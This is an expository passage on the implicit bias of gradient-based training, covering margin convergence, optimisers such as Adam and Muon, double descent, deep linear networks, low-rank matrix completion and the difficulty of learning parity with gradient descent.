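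This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the scores are large, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−score). An example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. If one support vector is closer than another, its larger contribution turns the boundary away from it, until all the support vectors are equally far away.

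The same tail makes convergence slow. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 1, and simplify the loss to e^(−s), where s is the score. With a learning rate of 1, s grows by about 5e^(−s) per step, so s ≈ log(5t) after t steps. If the weights start at (3, 0), they are the sum of a useful part, 0.6 times (1, 2), and an unwanted part, (2.4, −1.2). The unwanted part is at right angles to the input, so training never changes it, and its influence fades only as the useful part grows. After a million steps the loss is about 0.0000002, but the unwanted part is still 39 percent as long as the useful part. Reducing this to 10 percent takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ steps. So although the influence of the starting point eventually fades in classification, unlike in regression, it can outlast any practical training run.

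Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the same separator, so the separator depends on the loss as well as the data. They also found that gradient descent converges considerably faster when the step size grows to compensate for the vanishing gradient. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that large constant steps make the loss oscillate at first but do not change the limit for logistic loss.

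Because the margin grows slowly, a classifier can keep improving after its held-out loss begins to rise. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. After pass 50, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. The loss on those photographs rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier. The theorem does not cover this network, although its predictions fit the measurements.

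### Networks with nonlinear units

Part of the margin result extends to nonlinear networks. The main condition is homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. An L-layer network satisfies this if its units replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU units) and have no added constants. The theorem of Lyu and Li (2019), as summarised in *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), applies when gradient descent on a loss with an exponential tail gets every training example right. Any direction to which the weights converge then satisfies the first-order conditions for the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1.

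This result is weaker than the linear theorem, because a point can meet the first-order conditions without being even a local optimum. It also concerns the length of the weight vector, not the simplicity of the function the network computes. In the squared model, for instance, the shortest u minimises u₁² + u₂², which equals w₁ + w₂, so keeping the weights inside the network short favours a function with a few large weights. A similar argument helps explain the circuits that networks learn for modular addition.

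Regression with ReLU units is harder to analyse. A unit that outputs zero on an example receives no gradient from it, so the path of training determines which examples contribute. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places its result between two earlier ones. One is that training reaches exactly the smallest solution when all the inputs are at right angles to each other. The other is that in the worst case, even for a single unit, no useful function of the weights predicts the end point, although the distance travelled from the start is at most twice the minimum.

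Lai and colleagues studied models with one or two ReLU units on random high-dimensional inputs, which are nearly at right angles to each other. Gradient descent ends near the smallest solution, at a distance from it proportional to √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the input numbers. For 100 examples, each with a million numbers of variance 1, this distance is 0.01 times a constant. By a rough calculation, the smallest solution itself has a length on that scale when the labels are about 1 in size, so the distance is small in absolute terms but need not be small compared with the weights.

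### Adam and Muon

Most large networks train with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. While gradients are much larger than ε, nearly every weight moves by about the same amount, as in sign descent. Two theorems show that Adam's limit in linear classification depends on ε. With ε = 0, Adam approaches the largest margin for a given maximum absolute weight (the max-norm margin), but with any positive ε it eventually approaches the Euclidean maximum margin, as gradient descent does.

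*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long each phase lasts when Adam uses all the examples at every step. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates begin to resemble plain gradients after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸. By then the weights are long and nearly optimal for the max-norm margin, and gradient-like steps turn them very slowly. Reaching a given Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, so a run of ordinary length may well end before its theoretical limit affects the result.

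Adam's solution also depends on the batch size and the learning rate schedule. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin when it uses one example per step. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size. Gronich and Vardi studied deeper networks with ε = 0 and showed that Adam is biased towards the max-norm margin if the learning rate shrinks fast enough. For deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, they proved that no squared norm describes Adam's solution on all data sets. The divisors settle at values that depend on the path of training, so the final direction of the weights depends on their starting values.

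Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. In its ideal form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient to 1, so every component of the step is equally strong. This leads to weights with the largest margin for a given largest singular value of the weight matrix, called the spectral maximum margin. For a single example whose input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, ideal Muon selects diagonal weights in the ratio 1:1, whereas gradient descent selects 2:1.

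Implementations of Muon approximate its ideal step with five rounds of a polynomial formula, and they add a small constant when they normalise the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this practical version ends in the same direction as gradient descent in linear classification, given small enough steps. This is because Muon's step becomes almost proportional to the gradient once the gradient is much smaller than the constant. The theorem is about the limit of endless training, and the constant is typically 10⁻⁷, so real runs may stop long before the gradient gets that small, as with Adam.

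### Double descent

So far the labels have been correct. If they contain noise, a model that fits them exactly also fits the noise. The effect of that noise on new predictions depends strongly on the number of weights.

Suppose the true weights in the running example are (1, 2), and we add a second example with input (1, 2.1), whose correct answer is 5.2 but whose recorded label is 5.5. With two examples and two weights, the only exact fit is (−5, 5). The inputs are so alike that only large weights of opposite sign can produce the extra 0.3. If each input also has an irrelevant third number, 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, the smallest exact fit becomes about (1.01, 2.07, −0.15). The first two weights are nearly right again because the third fits most of the noise.

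This is a small case of double descent, which Morris and colleagues saw as the training set grew. It also occurs as the number of weights grows, with the peak in error where the model can only just fit the training set. A formula for the smallest solution makes this exact in a simple case. Let there be n examples, and let each of the d input numbers be independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Let the noise in the labels have variance σ², and let the true weights have squared length r². For d > n + 1, the expected squared error on new examples, beyond their own unavoidable noise, is

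r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

The first term arises because the solution lies in the span of n random inputs, which captures on average a fraction n/d of the true weights' squared length. The second term comes from fitting noise. For d < n − 1 there is in general no exact fit, and ordinary least squares has an error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). The table uses n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 4.

| Weights | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
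|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.36 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 3.97 |

The error peaks near 100 weights and then falls, but no model past the peak does as well as the one with 50 weights. With 10,000 weights, the noise is harmless only because the model has learned almost nothing. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero would have an error of 4.

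### When fitting noise does little harm

The result changes when the input numbers have unequal variances. Suppose there are still 100 examples and noise of variance 1, but a single input number of variance 1 carries the whole signal, with a true weight of 2, and another 10,000 input numbers of variance 0.001 are irrelevant. Each example's irrelevant inputs form a vector with squared length of about 10, and the vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The model can therefore use the weights on these inputs to correct each example's remaining error with little effect on the others.

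A correction of size r costs about r²/10 in squared weight length, so the smallest exact fit chooses the important weight w₁ to minimise approximately

Σ(yᵢ − w₁xᵢ)² + 10w₁²

The result is the same as if someone had added a penalty to ordinary least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. The important weight is about 1.82 instead of 2, which adds 0.03 to the squared error. Noise in that weight adds about 0.01, and the tags add another 0.01 on new inputs. The total squared error is about 0.05, even though the model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

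It fails if the irrelevant numbers have a larger variance or if there are fewer of them. If their variance is 1 instead of 0.001, the pull towards zero is a thousand times stronger, so the important weight shrinks to 0.02 and the model again learns almost nothing. If there are only 200 of them, with variance 0.05 to keep the tags the same length, the tags overlap and the noise alone adds an error of about 1.

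Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020. Their result requires the number of high-variance input directions to be small compared with the number of examples. The remaining directions must far outnumber the examples and have fairly similar variances, and the total variance must not be too large. These conditions concern the inputs, not the rule that produces the labels. Ordinary data may not meet them, and false labels did harm the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues.

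Varma and Hassibi point out that when the numbers of weights and examples grow in a fixed proportion, the error of an exact fit cannot shrink to the noise level. They therefore looked for the convex potential that gives the lowest error in this case, for Gaussian inputs, and found that it depends on the noise, the variances of the inputs and the distribution of the true weights. The best implicit bias for a linear model therefore varies with the task.

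## Low-rank matrices and networks without nonlinearities

A linear model with several outputs has a table of weights, called a matrix, instead of a single list. Some matrices have a structure called low rank, which a small table of facts can illustrate.

| | Moves | Eats | Grows | Has eyes | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

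This table is the sum of two patterns. In the shared pattern, both animals have the row (1, 1, 1, 1, ½, ½), which is the average of their properties. In the contrast pattern, the canary has the row (0, 0, 0, 0, ½, −½) and the salmon has the same row with the signs reversed. Within each pattern, every animal and every property has a number, and each cell is the product of its animal's number and its property's number. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it, and this table has rank two. Adding a thousand more animals would not change the rank, as long as each new row was a weighted sum of the canary's and the salmon's.

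The two patterns are also the table's singular modes, which means that their animal numbers, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles to each other, and so are their property numbers. Every table, including a layer's weight matrix, splits into modes this way. A mode's strength, or singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3 for the shared pattern and 1 for the contrast.

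### Learning the table with a hidden layer

A deep linear network has at least one hidden layer but no nonlinear function. With one hidden layer, it multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would compute the same function, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can express. Training is still nonlinear, because the slope of the loss with respect to a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

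Suppose the network has an input unit for each animal and an output unit for each property, and trains on the table above. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how each mode grows in such a network. They assumed squared error, very small steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. The last condition holds here because each animal has its own input unit. They also assumed starting weights that send each mode through a separate direction in the hidden layer, so that the modes do not interfere.

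A mode of strength s then behaves like a chain of two weights, p and q, with loss ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq)/τ and dq/dt = p(s − pq)/τ

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The strength that the network has learned so far is a = pq. By the product rule,

da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)/τ

If p and q start equal, they stay equal, so p² and q² are both equal to a and

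da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and it stops when a reaches s. A mode that starts at a₀ takes (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀) to reach half its final strength. If both modes start at 0.001, the shared pattern takes about 1.33τ and the contrast about 3.45τ. The table shows the network over the course of training, with the squared error summed over all twelve cells.

| Time, in units of τ | Shared pattern (final strength 3) | Contrast (final strength 1) | Squared error | Output for "salmon flies" |
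|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 7.98 | 0.06 |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

By contrast, in a network with a single matrix that starts at zero, every mode grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so both patterns reach half strength at the same time, 0.69τ.

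### Plateaus and saddle points

A smaller initial strength delays both modes and increases the time between them. If they start at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the shared pattern reaches half strength at about 2.49τ and the contrast at about 6.91τ. But the rise from 10 to 90 percent of full strength still takes 0.73τ for the shared pattern and 2.20τ for the contrast. As the initial strength shrinks, plateaus therefore take up more of the loss curve, and the drops between them look more sudden.

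The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some small steps lower the loss and others raise it. One saddle is at the origin, where every weight is zero and neither layer passes a gradient to the other. Another is where the network has learned the shared pattern perfectly but has no weights for the contrast. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli cite an earlier result that a linear network with one hidden layer has no local minima above the global minimum. Saddles can delay gradient descent in such a network, but there are no higher local minima to trap it, which was the problem that worried Rumelhart and colleagues.

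The number of hidden units limits how many modes the network can keep. A network too narrow to keep them all ends up with the strongest ones, so with one hidden unit, the network in the example would learn only the shared pattern. It would output ½ for "salmon flies" however long it trained.

In practice, starting weights do not keep the modes separate, so Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights. The training set had 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The measured growth of the modes was close to what the formula predicts. The modes grew similarly in a nonlinear network with a smooth S-shaped function in its hidden units, trained on the same task, though the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

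### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same equations as a theory of how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones, such as bird versus fish. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had reproduced this order, but they used hand-made data, so it was hard to tell which features of the data produced it.

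Saxe and colleagues generated their data with a simplified model of evolution. Each property passes down a family tree and occasionally flips on a branch, so items with a recent common ancestor have similar properties. They proved that the singular modes of the resulting table follow the branches of the tree, and that broader splits have larger singular values. A deep linear network that starts with small weights therefore learns the broad splits first, and the codes in its hidden layer separate in the same order. In the example above, the canary and the salmon have nearly the same hidden code until the contrast begins to grow.

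The theory also explains why a network can temporarily learn false associations. The network's output for "salmon flies" rises to nearly one half and then returns to zero, although no training example linked salmon with flying. This happens because the loss adds up the errors in all the cells, and the quickest way to reduce the total can increase the error in one of them. Saxe and colleagues proved that a linear network without a hidden layer never makes such temporary errors. Children also make errors that they cannot have learned directly, such as saying that worms have bones.

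Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that a category covers K items and M properties in a table of N items and F properties. Each of its properties is present with probability p in its members, and everywhere else in the table the probability is q. The network learns the category only if

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KM/√(NF) > 1

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network can learn it, but one of 30 items and 30 properties scores only 0.71. A large random table has fairly strong modes of its own, which hide the smaller category.

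When adults name things, they prefer a middle level of category, saying "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin". The simplest version of the theory does not predict this, because it always gives the advantage to the broadest category on purely tree-shaped data. To obtain an advantage for the middle level, Saxe and colleagues had to assume that categories at that level are strongly unlike one another. The network learns the strongest modes in the data first, so it learns broad categories first only when their modes are the strongest.

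### Tables with missing cells

When the whole table is available, networks with and without a hidden layer end up computing the same function. If cells are missing, many tables fit the data, and how the modes grow affects which one training reaches. Filling in the missing cells is called matrix completion, and a common example is predicting how people would rate films they have not seen. The training loss counts only the observed cells, so the error on the missing ones measures generalisation.

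A single matrix that starts at zero cannot fill in the table's missing cells, because they receive no gradient and stay at zero. In a product W₂W₁, each weight in W₂ affects a whole row of the table and each weight in W₁ affects a whole column, so fitting the observed cells also changes the missing ones.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied products wide enough to represent a matrix of any rank. They tried to recover symmetric 50-by-50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so many matrices fitted the measurements exactly. Gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero still recovered the original well. They conjectured that, as the step size and the starting point approach zero, gradient descent reaches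 the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This would be the matrix version of the squared model's tendency towards a small sum of absolute values.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture only for measurements whose weight matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. In matrix completion, this condition fails when two observed cells are in the same row. Their evidence for the general claim was experimental.

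Further experiments told against it. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with products of two, three and four matrices. When there were plenty of observed cells, every depth recovered the matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm directly. With fewer cells, the products of three and four matrices were clearly more accurate than the product of two. None of them minimised the nuclear norm. They reached a lower effective rank instead, at the cost of a higher nuclear norm. (Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy that Yunis used, so two equally strong modes give a value of 2.)

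Arora and colleagues also proved why depth matters, for infinitely small steps and layers that start in balance with one another, a condition that small random weights nearly meet. In a product of N matrices, a singular value of size a changes at a rate proportional to

N a^(2 − 2/N)

multiplied by the pull of the loss on that mode. For the same pull, a singular value of 1 moves 1,000 times as fast as one of 0.001 when N is 2, and 10,000 times as fast when N is 3. Strong modes grow while weak ones stay near zero, and the gap widens with depth. From these results Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm could describe the solution, but they did not prove it.

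### A table that drives every norm to infinity

Razin and Cohen (2020) gave the proof a year later in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. Their main example is a table with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing cell. The nuclear norm and the Euclidean norm are smallest when x is 0. Every exact completion has rank 2, but as x grows, one mode becomes much stronger than the other and the effective rank falls towards 1. A bias towards low rank would therefore make x large, whereas a bias towards small norms would keep it small.

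The argument uses the determinant, which for a 2-by-2 table is the product of the two diagonal cells minus the product of the other two. Every exact completion has a determinant of −1. Razin and Cohen showed that the determinant cannot change sign during training if the steps are tiny and the layers are balanced. With a random start, the determinant is positive half the time, and it then stays positive while the off-diagonal cells approach 1 and the bottom-right cell approaches 0. The product of x and the bottom-right cell must therefore stay above the product of the off-diagonal cells, which approaches 1. When the bottom-right cell has fallen to 0.01, x must be around 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, x grows without limit, and so does every norm of the table.

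This theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for products of two matrices that start as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and observed it in experiments with other starting values and greater depths. The theorem does not cover runs that start with a negative determinant.

The original conjecture applied only when training reaches a finite limit, so a diverging example does not strictly contradict it. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted it with a separate counterexample and proposed a different description, greedy low-rank learning. This procedure first looks for the best fit of rank 1. If that fit does not minimise the loss, it adds a tiny new component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then looks for a fit of rank 2, and so on until the loss is as low as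 possible. Under some technical assumptions, gradient descent on a product of two matrices follows this path in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, because near each plateau, as in the animal table, the mode with the strongest pull grows exponentially faster than the others. For deeper products, Li and colleagues proved the match only for the early part of training, but they found that the starting weights need not be as small. Since the procedure is greedy, it does not always find the exact fit with the lowest rank.

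A bias toward low rank is useful only for tables that have low rank. If the 0 in Razin and Cohen's example becomes 0.1, any network that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must give x a value of at least 10, whereas minimising the nuclear norm gives 0.1. A value of 10 is exactly right if a single pattern generated the table, but impossible if the entries are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

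### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

All of these results depend on small initial weights. In the earlier equation for a mode, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)/τ, suppose instead that every mode starts with p = 10 and q = 0, so that the network's output is still zero. To reach a strength of 3, q only has to grow to about 0.3, and p hardly changes, so the factor p² + q² rises only from 100 to 100.2. Because this factor is nearly constant, both modes reach half strength at about 0.007τ, the network never predicts that salmon fly, and there are no plateaus. With small initial weights, the same factor grew from 0.002 to 6 for the shared pattern.

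This is the difference between lazy and rich training, which the diagonal networks showed in a simpler form. For networks in general, the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, takes the place of the factor p² + q². For a network with output f and two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

where the sum runs over all weights w. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. For the chain of two weights, f(x) = pqx, so K(x, x′) = (p² + q²)xx′.

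If the kernel stays constant, even a nonlinear network trains like a linear model whose inputs are the slopes ∂f/∂w. By the argument for linear models, gradient descent on squared error then finds the exact fit that changes the weights least. Under a common way of scaling the weights, the kernel stays constant as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, because each weight needs to move only a vanishing amount. The hidden features then stay as they were at the start instead of adapting to the task. With other scalings, infinitely wide networks do learn features.

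Lazy training also removes the bias toward low rank. If W₁ starts as 10 times the identity matrix and W₂ as zero, W₁ hardly changes and the product trains like a single matrix, with its missing cells staying near zero. *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022) likewise describes deep products in general as having a low-rank bias only when training starts outside the neural tangent kernel regime. The task and the set of functions the network can express are the same in both regimes, so only the choice of starting weights determines whether the network uses the table's low rank.

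### Nonlinear networks

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that can be solved exactly and used to build intuition about harder ones. It is still uncertain how far the intuition from deep linear networks applies to nonlinear ones. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that the theory of how low rank emerges in training is "almost entirely limited" to deep linear networks. They describe work from 2025 showing that deep linear networks compress and separate classes of input layer by layer, much as nonlinear networks do, but they say that nobody has yet fully translated the theory to the nonlinear case.

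The experiments also cover nonlinear networks. Balzano and colleagues show the total change in one late layer's weights during training for four networks: a deep linear network and a fully connected nonlinear one on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which uses the architecture behind most language models) on CIFAR-10. In all four, a few singular values grew while the rest stayed small and almost unchanged. This agrees with the linear theory, but it does not show that the modes arrived one at a time or in order of their strength in the data.

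Some rules determine the output completely but leave every correlation between an individual input number and an output at zero. A deep linear network cannot learn such a rule from any starting weights, because the modes in the linear theory come from these correlations, and the strength s is therefore zero for every mode. A nonlinear network can express such a rule, but the linear theory does not predict whether gradient descent will find it.

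## Parity, a rule that gradient descent can hardly detect

The smallest rule of this kind is exclusive-or. If each of the two inputs is 1 when off and −1 when on, the answer is the product x₁x₂, which is −1 when exactly one input is on. Multiplying the answer by x₁ gives x₂, since x₁² = 1, and x₂ averages zero over the four possible pairs of inputs. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so neither input alone gives any information about the answer.

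A network without hidden units cannot compute parity. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding hidden units makes the computation possible, and back-propagation can train them.

Parity extends exclusive-or to longer inputs. An input is a list of n bits, each 1 or −1, and S is a fixed set of relevant bits. The answer is the product of the relevant bits,

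χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, for i in S

which is 1 if an even number of them are −1. The learner sees inputs and answers but does not know S.

### Finding parity with equations

A small network can compute any parity. If m of the k relevant bits are −1, their sum is k − 2m, so a weighted sum of the inputs determines m. The parity is cos(πm), so a single unit with a cosine activation can compute it. ReLU units can build a zigzag that passes through the same points. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) report in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that about 1.5 hidden units per input bit are enough.

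Parity is also easy to find from examples, by an algorithm that does not use gradients. Write each bit as 0 or 1 instead of 1 or −1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose that 110 is odd, 011 is even and 111 is even:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0, so the relevant bits are the second and third. This procedure is Gaussian elimination with arithmetic modulo 2. Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that it needs only slightly more than n random examples.

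The procedure needs correct labels, because a few false ones make the equations inconsistent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm learns noisy parity in subexponential time, still far slower than solving equations. Without noise, parity has a short description, a small network that computes it and a fast method that finds it.

### The gradient's dependence on the target

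Gradient descent updates weights using averages over examples, and these averages barely depend on which parity is the target. Let f be the network's output, y the correct answer and ½(f − y)² the loss. The derivative of the population loss with respect to a weight w is E[(f − y)g], where g = ∂f/∂w and E is the average over all inputs. Only the E[yg] term depends on the target.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to just one of the two sets, and this averages to zero. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like 2ⁿ axes at right angles to one another, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

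Σ E[gχ_S]² = E[g²]

where the sum runs over all sets S. If the target is a random parity, the expected square of the part that depends on it is E[g²]/2ⁿ. Adding up over all weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, in which the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/2ⁿ. Here G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The bound holds for any architecture, and also for common classification losses.

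For 30 bits, the target-dependent part is typically about 1/33,000 of G. For 100 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Random batches add sampling error, which shrinks only as 1/√B for a batch of B examples. A batch therefore needs on the order of 2ⁿ examples, the number of possible inputs, for the target-dependent part to stand out from this error.

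Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and ten ReLU units per input bit, which is more than enough to express every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They note that the difficulty comes from the random choice of relevant bits. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it by reading the bits one at a time.

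This difficulty can arise without misleading local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree of n − 1 small trainable tables, which computes the parity of n bits when every table contains exclusive-or. The paper proves that the tree's loss has no misleading local minimum of minimum norm. Yet from one point where the network has learned half the rule, every path along which the loss falls has order at least n/2. Paths of high order are almost flat at first. On a path of order 25, for instance, the loss falls as the 25th power of the distance moved, so a move of 0.1 lowers it by about 10⁻²⁵.

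### Statistical queries

An earlier version of this argument applies to a wider class of algorithms. In the statistical-query model, a learner can request the population average of any bounded function of the input and the answer, and it receives a value correct to within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01. The reply to a query depends on the target only through the target's correlation with one function. By the sum of squares above, at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation above 0.01 with that function. For all the others, zero is within the tolerance of the true correlation, so a learner that always receives zero rules out at most 10,000 parities per query. With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion parities, so the learner may need more than 100,000 queries. With 100 bits it may need about 10²⁶.

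Each slope in a gradient step is an average of this kind, so the limit applies to gradient descent if those averages are accurate only to within a similar tolerance. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that, with numerical precision τ, random batches much larger than 1/τ² give the learner no more power than statistical queries. Smaller batches can preserve details of individual examples, so the limit need not hold for them.

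Abbe and Sandon developed a related measure called cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For random parities it is 1/2ⁿ. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that noisy gradient descent has an error rate on new examples of at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^¼

where C is the cross-predictability, m is the batch size and σ is the amount of noise in each update. J is the total length of the steps that the same network would take if its labels were random. When m is huge and C is tiny, training on parity is almost indistinguishable from training on random labels, so the network can do little better than guess. The noise can be far too small to matter if someone added it to the labels instead, and Gaussian elimination would still work.

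In a 2018 experiment, Abbe and Sandon generated images of a 13-by-13 grid whose squares were black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The training loss fell as it does for photographs with random labels, even though these labels followed a rule. The same 1,000 images would have been more than enough to find the rule by Gaussian elimination, which has only 169 unknowns to solve for in this task.

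These limits do not cover every form of gradient descent. In their 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon also proved that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network needs specially constructed starting weights, but these do not depend on the target. Welper (2020) proved a similar result in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* by adding a handcrafted network to an ordinary one. If some algorithm can find good weights for the ordinary network, gradient descent on the extended network finds the same weights, using one more step than the algorithm does.

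Welper says his construction is not meant for practical use. In both constructions, the gradient steps carry out another algorithm that the designer has built into the network. The constructions show that gradient descent can sometimes learn parity, but they do not help a network with ordinary random weights, which contains no such algorithm.

### Three relevant bits out of 50

Parity becomes easier when only a few bits are relevant. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, which a computer can test in an instant. The gradient also depends more strongly on the target, because the sum of squares is now divided among only 19,600 candidates instead of 2⁵⁰.

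In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many ordinary networks learn such sparse parities. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and drew fresh examples at every step. For every combination of architecture, loss, initialisation and batch size in their main experiments, some learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16. In almost all the architectures, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

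Training probably did not find the right bits through random fluctuations. A random search would have succeeded almost at once in some runs, but none of the million runs succeeded that early. The time to success depended heavily on the starting weights and little on the training examples. Beyond a certain point, widening the network also stopped speeding up training, whereas a random search would keep benefiting from more parallel attempts.

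Barak and colleagues explain the success by a small but consistent difference between the slopes for relevant and irrelevant bits. Consider one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with a loss of minus the answer times the output. The slope for weight i is

−E[χ_S(x) xᵢ M(x)]

where M is 1 if the sum of the bits is positive and 0 if it is negative. If bit i is relevant, multiplying χ_S by xᵢ removes that bit from the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the multiplication adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. M usually correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. With five bits, two of them relevant, the slope is −0.1875 for each relevant weight and +0.0625 for each irrelevant one. A gradient step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others.

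Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. When the number of relevant bits, k, is even, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. With four relevant bits out of 51, n^(k−1) is about 130,000. Their convergence proof for ReLU networks requires special starting weights and large batches, but their experiments succeeded without either. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), which builds on this work, emphasises that the width needed for these guarantees does not depend on n.

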